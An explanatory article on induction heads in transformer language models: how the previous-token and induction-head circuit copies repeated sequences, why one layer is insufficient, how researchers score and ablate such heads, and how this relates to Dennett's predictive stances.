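# Induction heads and in-context copying: how far a circuit predicts what language models do

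## What are induction heads, and what does it take to predict behavior from them?

Induction heads are components of language models that copy from earlier text. When the current word has occurred before, an induction head raises the probability of the word that followed it last time. Researchers at Anthropic first described these components in 2021. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat them as the standard example of a mechanism found inside a language model.

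The behavior shows most clearly on nonsense. If a language model is given a string of random pieces of text, *lamp seven ould Peru if gravel the*, and then the first three pieces again, *lamp seven ould*, it will usually continue with *Peru if gravel the*. The only reason to expect *Peru* after *ould* is that it followed *ould* earlier in the text.

### Tokens, loss and attention heads

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or sometimes single characters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, stresses that the bare model does nothing else. To produce text, a program picks a token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Given "Twinkle twinkle", the model will most likely continue with "little star", because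 those words follow in the text it learned from. A random string has no usual continuation in that text, so whatever lets the model finish it has to work from the prompt.

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The unit is the nat, and lower is better; a token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a common size in the early experiments, no model can average below about 11.1 nats when a random string first appears. When the string repeats, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent has a loss of about 0.1 nats. The model improves by using the earlier text, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. This is called in-context learning.

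A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to act as an assistant, which makes it a post-trained model. The distinction matters for copying because a base model continues a nonsense string, while a post-trained model may well ask what the user meant by it.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers at every position. One part of each layer processes each position separately. The other part consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head divides a fixed total of weight among that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from the positions that receive weight. A head "attends" to a token when it puts weight on it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel,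 so a head can use results only from heads in earlier layers.

### The induction rule and its discovery

The usual shorthand for an induction head's behavior is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. When token A appears again, the head attends to the token B that followed it earlier and makes B more likely as the next token. Once B is added to the text, the head does the same with the token that followed B, and repeating this step is enough to reproduce a whole passage. If the current token has not occurred before, the head has nothing to copy and contributes almost nothing.

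A and B can be any tokens. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Survives the Reset* that no part of the mechanism depends on what a token means. The mechanism needs two heads, which together form an induction circuit. A previous-token head writes into each position which token came just before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses that information to find the B that followed the earlier A. To support their point, Fittschen and colleagues built such a circuit by hand in a model with otherwise random weights, using a few statistics from a trained model but none of its weights. They then trained the model on 30 million words of English. It reached a loss of about 4.26 nats, as did a model that had inherited everything but its vocabulary from earlier training on 100 million words of English. A model that started from purely random weights reached 4.48.

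Induction heads were discovered through work on attention-only transformers with at most two layers, described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper credits the discovery to co-author Chris Olah. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, some second-layer heads often attended to earlier instances of the token that came next, for example inside the name "Dursley". This suggested the rule. The team reasoned that a head following it should work equally well on random tokens, which they called likely "the hardest test" because statistics about which words usually go together don't help there. They ran a random sequence repeated three times in a row, and the heads attended to the positions they expected from the rule.

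In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, well beyond literal copying.

Researchers have since found induction heads in many models. The usual measure is the prefix-matching score, a head's average attention to the correct earlier position in a random sequence shown twice. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for eight small open models, where chance is about 0.011. Post-trained models also have induction heads, though perhaps not many. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that seven of the 1,024 heads in Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both attend to the correct earlier position and copy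 the token there.

Training would favor induction heads because text often repeats itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) counted repeats in a popular training dataset and found that about 60 percent of tokens had already appeared within the same stretch of some 4,000 tokens. That is a high upper limit on the share of tokens the simple rule could predict, since some repeats follow a different token than they did before.

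### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material makeup and the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. This works well in chess, where a player may have very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, and a sensible opponent will play one of those.

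A prediction from the induction circuit belongs to Dennett's design stance, although nobody designed the circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The design stance still applies, since Dennett used it for hearts and kidneys as well as for clocks. One might instead explain the same event from the intentional stance, by saying that the model believes it is looking at a list that somebody has started to repeat, and that it wants to continue the list correctly.

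Copying is a good test for comparing the circuit account with the intentional stance, because we can use each to predict which behaviors will appear and easily check the predictions token by token. Using random strings also removes most of the influence of background knowledge. In some settings, copying serves no goal that anyone would think to attribute to the model, so the two accounts can make different predictions. The test is hard for the intentional stance because copying involves an exact sequence of tokens. Dennett granted that the stance cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, only things like which side the politician will take. Whether this limitation settles the comparison depends on how specific an attribution of beliefs and desires we can make before seeing the model's output.

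### What counts as a prediction

An account can fit a system's behavior without predicting it. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which one could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. *grokking the intentional stance*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suggests requiring the account to hold up in situations unlike those it was built from. A prediction therefore has to specify which behavior will appear, under what conditions, and when that behavior should fail.

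Mechanistic explanations can have the same flaw. Saying that a model copies because it contains heads that copy is what Millière and Buckner call re-description. This is a risk with induction heads because the definition of the term changed. In 2021, it was a prediction that these heads would copy random sequences, and they could have failed the test. A year later, Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the right earlier position and raises the probability of the token there. This was reasonable, since reading a mechanism directly off the weights is much harder in large models. But copying random tokens no longer counts as a successful prediction about induction heads, because the definition now requires it.

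Elhage and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They selected heads that read strongly from an earlier head, then examined that same connection to confirm the rule, which could have been circular. They answered that a strong connection could equally have favored mismatched tokens, but in every induction head it favored matches. Olah later reported a software error in the selection step. The quantity they had computed responded specifically to the kind of connection an induction head needs, so the selection was less neutral than it looked. But it still measured only the connection's strength, not whether it favored matches or mismatches, so most of their answer holds.

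The definition of an induction head covers only a single head's effect, so using it to predict the whole model's output is not circular. The next token depends on the sum of what hundreds of heads and all the other parts contribute, and these could outweigh a handful of induction heads. It is also not circular to predict things the definition leaves out, such as how many layers a model needs or what happens during training. Someone who had only noticed that language models tend to repeat repeated strings could predict the next repetition without knowing about circuits. Knowing the circuit therefore has to make further predictions possible, and the clearest candidate is predicting what will happen when somebody removes a part.

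Five predictions meet this standard to varying degrees.

- A model with a working induction circuit will continue an arbitrary sequence word for word once its beginning has reappeared, including sequences of tokens that never occur together in ordinary text. This should stop when an experimenter disables the induction heads, a procedure called ablation. The hedge is that other components may do the same job. Barez and colleagues warn that finding one mechanism behind a behavior does not show that it is the only one.

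- Copying should go wrong when the match is ambiguous. If A was followed by B in one place and by C in another, a head that looks only at the current token has no basis for choosing between them. Elhage and colleagues already saw signs that some heads match on more than one preceding token, so the sharp form of this prediction holds only for the simplest circuit.

- A transformer with a single layer of attention should never acquire the ability, however long it trains. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the reason in brief: at the start, the position that holds B and the position of the second A have no information in common. An earlier layer has to carry A's identity over to B before a later one can match it. An architecture that supplied this information in some other way would be exempt.

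- Training loss should fall when the circuit forms, and mostly on tokens that repeat earlier text. With repetition as common as Godey and Artzi found, the fall should be large enough to show in the average. That it should be sudden does not follow from the rule. For that one needs a separate claim about how training puts the two heads together.

- Models should learn from examples in the prompt by means of induction heads. This is the boldest of the five and the least well specified. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads also follow a looser rule, in which an earlier pair merely resembles the current one, so that a French sentence can guide its English translation. Unless somebody fixes beforehand what counts as resemblance, nearly any output will fit. The literal rule is much easier to hold to account. If the answer to a task appears nowhere in the prompt, there is nothing for the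 head to copy, and disabling it should make no difference.

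## How does the circuit copy a sequence?

To copy the token that followed an earlier A, a model has to find that token's position and then raise the probability of predicting the same token next. An induction head uses different weights for each step, so researchers can study the steps separately.

### How an attention head works

For each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer adds to this vector, and Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. In their small models, the vector typically had 768 dimensions, while a single head worked with only 64. A position's vector therefore has room to hold information about its own token separately from information that heads bring in from other positions.

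From each vector x, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v, by multiplying x by three matrices of weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The query at the current position i and the key at position j give a score:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

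attention(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / [e^score(i, 1) + e^score(i, 2) + … + e^score(i, i)]

The weights add up to one, and the sum stops at i because the head cannot use later text. Since the formula is exponential, a position that scores 6 points more than another gets e^6, or about 403, times as much weight. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the vector at position i.

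### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices work in pairs. Ignoring the √d scaling, the score is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ. The head brings W_O W_V xⱼ from position j, multiplied by the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues call W_Q and W_K the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends, and W_O and W_V the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests a thought experiment to show that an attention head computes where to attend separately from what to copy. It involves running a model once, saving all the attention weights, and running the model again with those weights frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the rest is linear, so one can work out each token's effect on the output separately and add up the effects.

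The model outputs logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. In a one-layer model, each circuit amounts to a table with a row and a column for every token. The QK table lists the score between each current token and each earlier one, and the OV table lists how much each attended token changes each logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

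The separation causes recognizable errors. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and so raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its output depends only on "keep". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in one-layer models.

### Matching on the token before

An induction head has to attend to B because A came before it. B's vector doesn't contain A's identity at the start, so a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds it. That head attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the current position's vector. The vector at B then encodes both B and the fact that the previous token was A.

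The induction head's key matrix reads the second part, and its query matrix reads the current token in the ordinary way. If E(t) is the vector for token t, the score becomes

score(i, j) = E(tᵢ)ᵀ M E(tⱼ₋₁)

where M combines the induction head's QK circuit with the previous-token head's OV circuit. The score compares the current token with the token just before position j, and it is high when the two are the same. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the token at j itself has almost no influence on the score. That is why B can be any token.

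This arrangement is called K-composition because one head's output goes into another head's keys. In Q-composition it goes into the queries, and in V-composition into the values. V-composition changes what a head moves but not where it attends. Elhage and colleagues found that V-composition contributed little in their two-layer model.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for this circuit, even without feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The first head always attends one place back, so it can use relative position alone, while the second can use content alone.

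Trained models can come close to this design. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes a two-layer model with 32 possible tokens and 32 positions, small enough to display all of its weights. The model learned to supply the label that followed a given item earlier in the prompt. In the first layer, the large weights link each position to the one before it. In the second layer, they link the current token to matching tokens that the first layer has moved. The output weights turn the attended token into a prediction, and the remaining weights are mostly noise.

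*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a more direct test of how the two layers work together. The experimenters cut the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output, but let the second layer keep using what those heads had written. Accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent, so almost everything the first layer contributed to the task reached the output through the second layer.

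Larger models are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the keys of two induction heads back to two earlier heads that mostly attend to the previous token. It did this by changing what passed between the heads and observing the output, but did not confirm the connection in the weights.

The formula above describes the simplest two-head circuit, and real circuits often use other information too, even in small models. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the heads in one small model also used information from paths other than the previous-token heads and the tokens themselves. When Elhage and colleagues corrected their software error, they found that two of their induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

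### Copying and the eigenvalue test

Once the induction head attends to B, its OV circuit has to raise B's logit. The same should generally hold for any token, so the large positive numbers in the OV table should lie on the diagonal, where the attended token and the output token are the same.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarize copying in a single number. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if multiplying by M only stretches, shrinks or flips it, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted mix of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to the mix raises the logits of the same mix. A matrix that copies should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones, and many complex ones. The eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, so a positive total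 means that tokens raise their own logits on average.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, although a one-layer model has no induction heads. Copying is therefore common among attention heads. An induction head also attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. In a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, attending to the first might change the two logits by −1 and +3, and attending to the second by −2 and +4. The matrix of these changes has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit.

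Measurements on individual tokens also show that a head can copy unevenly. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied small diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They calculated which logit each token in the vocabulary would raise most through one induction head. Only about one token in five raised its own logit most. In a random sample of 26 tokens, the tokens' effects on their own logits still stood out, so the head did copy in general. But a model that reproduces long sequences without mistakes probably needs several such heads, or other components that add to the same logit.

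### A worked example

Suppose a model has read the text *k d p m k d p*, where each letter is one token. The current token is the second *p*, at position 7. The induction head gives a high score to any position right after a *p*, which here is only position 4. Suppose position 4 scores 6 and the other six positions score 0.

| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Attention from position 7 |
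|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | d | k | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | p | d | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | m | p | 6 | 0.985 |
| 5 | k | m | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | d | k | 0 | 0.002 |
| 7 | p | d | 0 | 0.002 |

The attention to *m* is e^6/(e^6 + 6), which is 403.4/409.4, or about 0.985. Suppose that full attention to a token would raise its logit by 15. The head then adds about 14.8 to the logit of *m*. If 50,000 other tokens have logits near zero, *m* has a probability of about 98 percent. The OV circuit has to be this strong for the one correct token to outweigh the rest of the vocabulary combined.

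After *m* is added to the text, the circuit repeats the same computation from position 8. The only earlier *m* is at position 4, so the head now attends to position 5 and favors *k*. After *k* is added, the head attends to both positions that follow an earlier *k*, and each holds a *d*. Each *d* gets a little under half of the attention, for a total of about 99 percent. The next steps give *p* and then *m*.

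The same thing happens when the model only reads a repeated text. At the second *k*, the head raises the probability of *d*. But it could not have predicted that *k*, because the token before it, *m*, had not occurred earlier. The rule therefore predicts the second copy only from its second token onward.

Catruna and Radoi measured scores of about this size in their diffusion models. The match contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other part was below 2.4. In a longer text, a score of 6 gives the match a smaller share of the attention. With one match among 2,000 positions and a score of 0 everywhere else, the matching position would receive only 17 percent. The score would have to rise to nearly 12 to bring that back to 98.5 percent. In Catruna and Radoi's 512-token sequences, each model had four or five induction heads, which put between 25 and 70 percent of their attention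 on the right position.

The example also leaves out what a head does when nothing matches. Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text, whose value vector is small, so the head writes almost nothing. If all the scores were equal instead, the head would spread its attention evenly and write an average of every token so far. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found that the strongest induction head in GPT-2 small also attended mostly to the start token on the first pass through a random sequence. On the second pass, it attended mostly to the token that had followed the current one on the first pass. It also gave higher scores to that token's close neighbors than to tokens further away, so its match was less exact than the one in the table.

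### Why one layer is not enough

A head in the first layer can only use the model's initial vectors, each of which encodes the token at one position and perhaps the position itself. The head's score for position j therefore cannot depend on the token before j.

The rule gives *m* for the string *p m d k p* and *k* for *d m p k p*. In both strings, *m* is at position 2, *k* is at position 4 and the current token is a *p* at position 5. A first-layer head therefore gives *m* and *k* the same scores in both strings, so it cannot attend more to *m* in the first and more to *k* in the second. The strings differ only in that the earlier *p* and the *d* have swapped places, and neither of their vectors contains any information about the token that comes next.

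Later processing could in principle piece the answer together from many heads that each carry part of the text. However, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that for a one-layer model to apply the rule correctly to every text of length n, its size must grow at least in proportion to n. They define size as the number of heads times the dimension of the vectors times the bits of precision in each number. A two-layer model can apply the rule with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of n.

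The proof uses the model to send a message between two people. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. If Alice sends a single message without knowing Bob's number, it must contain at least k bits, since Bob might need any of them. The text given to the model contains Alice's bits, with one of Bob's tokens before each. Bob's tokens are all 0 except for a question mark before the bit he needs, and the text ends with another question mark. Bob's bit follows the first question mark, so a model that applies the rule will output it.

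In a one-layer model, the attention on each of Alice's tokens doesn't depend on the token before it, so Alice can work out their combined effect on a head without knowing where Bob's question mark is. For each head, she sends Bob a weighted average of her tokens' values, along with the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the effect of his own tokens to get the answer. The length of Alice's message is proportional to the size of the model, so a model that was too small would let Bob answer correctly from fewer than k bits, which is impossible. This method doesn't work with a second layer, because by then the vector at each of Alice's tokens may contain information from Bob's token just before it.

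The theorem describes how a model's size must grow with the length of its input, and it constrains models of ordinary size very little. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a size of 147,456 by this measure, far more than the 2,048 tokens that the models of Elhage and colleagues could read. So the theorem alone doesn't rule out such a model following the rule.

One-layer models do not seem to learn to copy sequences during training. Catruna and Radoi trained ordinary language models with one, two and three layers for 250,000 steps each, then compared their predictions on repeated and unrepeated random tokens. The one-layer models predicted repeated tokens almost no better than unrepeated ones. In the two-layer models, repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by about 3.5 nats, making the probability roughly 30 times higher.

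As a substitute for induction, one-layer models learn to copy earlier tokens to places where training makes them plausible. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that help when a name is one token in one place and two in another. If " Ralph", with a leading space, occurred earlier and the current token is "R", the head attends to the full name and predicts "alph". This resembles induction, but it depends on having learned in training that "R" and "alph" make up "Ralph", so it doesn't work on random tokens.

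The two-layer requirement also depends on the architecture. One layer is enough if the model mixes each key with the one before it, as in an experiment on training by Olsson and colleagues. Without any position information, a previous-token head cannot directly pick out the previous token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a three-layer design for that case, in which the first layer works out the positions.

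### Pointer arithmetic

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. It follows the same rule, but the first head copies a position instead of a token. In the example, the current *p* is at position 7. The first head attends to the earlier *p* and copies its position, 3, into the vector at position 7. A later head adds one, attends to position 4 and copies *m*. This is Q-composition because the copied position goes into the later head's query.

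A model can easily add one to a position if it represents positions as waves. Position n corresponds to pairs of numbers (cos αn, sin αn) for several values of α. Rotating each pair by its angle α turns the code for position 3 into the code for position 4. The dot product of a rotated pair with the corresponding pair for position j is cos(α(4 − j)), which has its maximum at j = 4. A single wave repeats, so it has other maxima, but the sum over several waves is largest only at j = 4.

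A set of exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, has readers build both versions of the circuit by hand. In the version without a previous-token head, the first head looks for an earlier copy of the current token, but the best match is always the current token itself. The solution adds a term that lowers the attention score at the current position.

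The evidence for pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 is incomplete. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence. It found two heads that attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token, even in random text. Changing the position information in the output of these heads and of the induction heads had a large effect on later heads, while changing only which token had repeated had little effect. So GPT-2 small does pass positions from token to token, but in this task later heads used them to choose between two names. The paper also did not check in the weights that the two heads attending to earlier copies copy positions.

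GPT-2 small also contains K-composition. *Talking Heads* (2024) identifies a previous-token head in layer 4 that affects the keys of an induction head in layer 5. The same model may therefore use both mechanisms.

Pointer arithmetic works only if a head can copy positions. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes rotary position embeddings as the default in many large language models. These embeddings rotate the queries and keys according to position but put no position information into the values, so a head has no position to copy. K-composition works whether or not a head can copy positions.

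Although both mechanisms predict the same next token, removing the previous-token heads should stop copying by K-composition but not by pointer arithmetic.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so the head copies errors as readily as facts. If a text contains "the capital of Australia is Sydney" and later repeats "the capital of Australia is", the head will favor "Sydney". Whether the model writes "Sydney" depends on how strongly its other components favor "Canberra".

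The length of the match doesn't affect the score either. When the head predicts *m* after *k d p m k d p*, three tokens in a row have matched, but the score depends only on the last one. It would be just as high if only *p* had matched, which matters most when the same token has been followed by different tokens. This is a limit of the simplest circuit, not of two-layer models in general. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

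The rule also has no stopping point. In the worked example, the original text contained *k d p m* once and then *k d p*. After the model adds *m*, the head favors *k* again, then *d*, *p* and *m*, and so on indefinitely. Each round adds another copy of the sequence for the head to match. If a model stops after one repetition, something outside this circuit must outweigh the induction head.

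## Do models continue arbitrary repeated sequences because of this circuit?

An induction circuit can copy any sequence, but many other components of a trained model could be doing the copying. To find out which ones matter, researchers need to test the model on a task it can solve only by copying and measure what happens when they change the circuit.

### The repeated-random-token test

In the standard test, a model reads a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Wang (2026) built 32 such prompts in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, each with a start token, 128 random tokens from the whole vocabulary and the copy. Because each block is new and random, only copying from the first block can help the model predict the second.

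With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss of a model that copies well should fall from at least ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, on the first copy to nearly zero on the second. Models tend to have a loss above 10.8 nats on the first copy because they assign more probability to tokens that would make sense in ordinary text. The first token of the second copy, which the model cannot predict, adds about 0.08 nats to the average loss over 128 tokens.

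Wang calls the difference between the two losses the induction gain:

induction gain = average loss on the first copy − average loss on the second copy

If removing some heads cuts the gain from 10 nats to 2, it has destroyed 80 percent of the copying by this measure.

The test is easy in that nearly every token has a single earlier match, so even the simplest induction rule should work. Only about one block in seven contains any token twice. But sampling from the whole vocabulary includes some tokens that hardly ever appeared in training. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by shuffling the tokens of real documents.

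### Prefix-matching and copying scores

Researchers use the same kind of text to find induction heads. Suppose a block of N tokens occupies positions 1 to N and its copy occupies positions N + 1 to 2N. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the prefix-matching score as an average of attention weights:

score = [attention(N + 1, 2) + attention(N + 2, 3) + … + attention(2N − 1, N)] / (N − 1)

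For *k d p m k d p m*, N is 4, and the first term is the attention from the second *k*, at position 5, to the first *d*, at position 2. A head that always attends to the right token scores 1. Olsson and colleagues showed models a sequence of 25 tokens four times, while Bajaj and colleagues showed a sequence of 1,000 tokens twice.

The copying score measures how much a head's output favors the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues ran each head on 25 random tokens and calculated how its output changed every logit. They subtracted the average change, set negative values to zero, and compared the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sample. The score runs from −1, when the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the attended token.

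A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. Olsson and colleagues found one in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. Many later experiments use only the prefix-matching score. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, defend this choice by arguing that copying is also common among less relevant heads.

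Neither score has a natural cutoff, so the number of induction heads counted in a model depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3 percent of heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more on prefix matching, and the highest score was 0.98.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the definition

These two behaviors define an induction head, so finding such heads in a model that copies random tokens is weak evidence about how it copies. Some head has to move the earlier token's identity to the current position, and that head will probably score well on tests of both behaviors whether the model uses a previous-token head or pointer arithmetic.

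Prefix-matching scores are also a poor guide to how well a model copies. *Reading Without a Reader* compared the highest score in each of eight small models with how much the model gained from earlier text. The correlation was 0.57, which could easily be chance with only eight models (p = 0.139).

One way to avoid this circularity is to identify the circuit from the weights before testing any behavior. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores also had the expected K-composition with previous-token heads, and that these heads' copying scores agreed with the eigenvalue test. So in these models, defining induction heads by behavior or by mechanism identifies mostly the same heads.

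Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, reported a further test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis replaced the attention of individual heads in two-layer models with simple hand-written rules and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss survived. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back preserved 99 percent of its contribution. Making the induction head attend only to exact matches and to the first token preserved about 65 percent. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percent, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

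Wang looked for the circuit in the weights of GPT-2 small. For each pair of heads, Wang calculated how closely the directions the earlier head writes match the directions the later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the earlier head's writing matrix and R is the later head's reading matrix. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and if the two heads' directions were unrelated, C² would average 1/768 in this model, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

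Out of 28,512 possible connections between heads, 1,051 stood out. Wang then used a standard algorithm to sort the heads into densely connected groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads that behave as induction heads on random tokens. All five had their strongest K-composition with the same previous-token head in layer 4. The calculation used no text, so it could have failed to connect these heads.

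### Removing the heads

An ablation is needed to show that a model uses the circuit, because the wiring only shows that it could. The crudest ablation sets a head's output to zero. This can disturb later layers that normally receive that output, so many researchers replace the output with its average over ordinary text. The average keeps the usual level of activity but contains no information about the current prompt.

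Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, but only in models of up to six layers. In the main version of the experiment, they froze the attention weights while setting a head's output to zero. This isolates the effect of what an induction head itself writes, but misses the importance of a previous-token head, which works by changing where a later head attends. They also measured how predictions improved over the course of ordinary text, rather than how well the models copied random tokens.

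Wang measured copying directly and found that replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in the group with their averages removed 94.7 percent of GPT-2 small's induction gain. Doing the same to five random sets of 30 heads, each matching the group's number of heads in every layer, removed a median of 1.9 percent. So the model's copying depends on this group, and general damage from losing 30 heads does not explain the result.

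Removing only the five induction heads eliminated 60.8 percent of the copying gain. The other 25 heads have little effect individually, but together they preserve much of the copying when the five are gone. The remaining gain would not be enough for reliable word-for-word continuation. If the intact gain were 10 nats, about 3.9 would remain, making a typical correct token roughly 50 times as likely as on its first appearance. A token that started at one in 50,000 would reach only one in 1,000. Because these figures are averages, the model may still copy some tokens well.

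In another experiment, Wang chose two directions in the residual stream because many heads use them and they contain more information about position than about tokens. Deleting them at every layer destroyed 92.3 percent of the gain in GPT-2 small and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, it destroyed 89.5 percent of the gain but raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats. A model that damaged can hardly predict anything, so its failure to copy is weak evidence about induction.

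*Reading Without a Reader* shows that parts of the model other than attention heads also matter. In Pythia-70m, removing the best induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward part of the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Feed-forward parts may help with copying, or the model may work badly in general without one.

### Ablations in larger models

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to predict artificial token sequences from patterns earlier in the prompt. Removing every induction head reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to use the earlier text. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three models.

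Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average, then did the same for random heads in the same layers. In one task, the models saw ten labeled four-letter sequences and had to label another. Sequences like X H X H had the label "Foo" and sequences with no pattern had the label "Bar", so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

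| Change to the model | Accuracy of Llama-3-8B (%) | Accuracy of InternLM2-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Top 1% of heads removed | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Top 3% of heads removed | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Top 3% kept, induction attention blocked | 58.7 | 61.2 |

Removing about ten heads eliminated most of Llama's ability to do the task. In the experiment in the last row, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped them from attending to labels and punctuation that had followed similar tokens earlier. This reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the heads did in Llama, and more in InternLM2. The result connects the loss of accuracy to the attention pattern that defines induction heads, rather than to some unrelated function the same heads might have.

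The task gives only indirect evidence about verbatim continuation. The correct label appears in the prompt, but the model has to choose between two labels, and it could fail to recognize the pattern while still being able to copy. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms may also contribute.

These models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose weights are usually available only to their developers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method for explaining why a head attends where it does. The method uses features, which are directions in a model's vectors that represent recognizable content, and adds the explanation to a graph of the steps leading to an output. It could help show whether a large model's copying heads match on the preceding token, but researchers would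 still need ablations to show that the copying depends on those heads.

### Nonsense and meaningful text

Language models can also repeat a sentence without copying it token by token. Feucht and colleagues distinguish token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which is split into several tokens, a token induction head attends to the first token and a concept induction head attends to the last.

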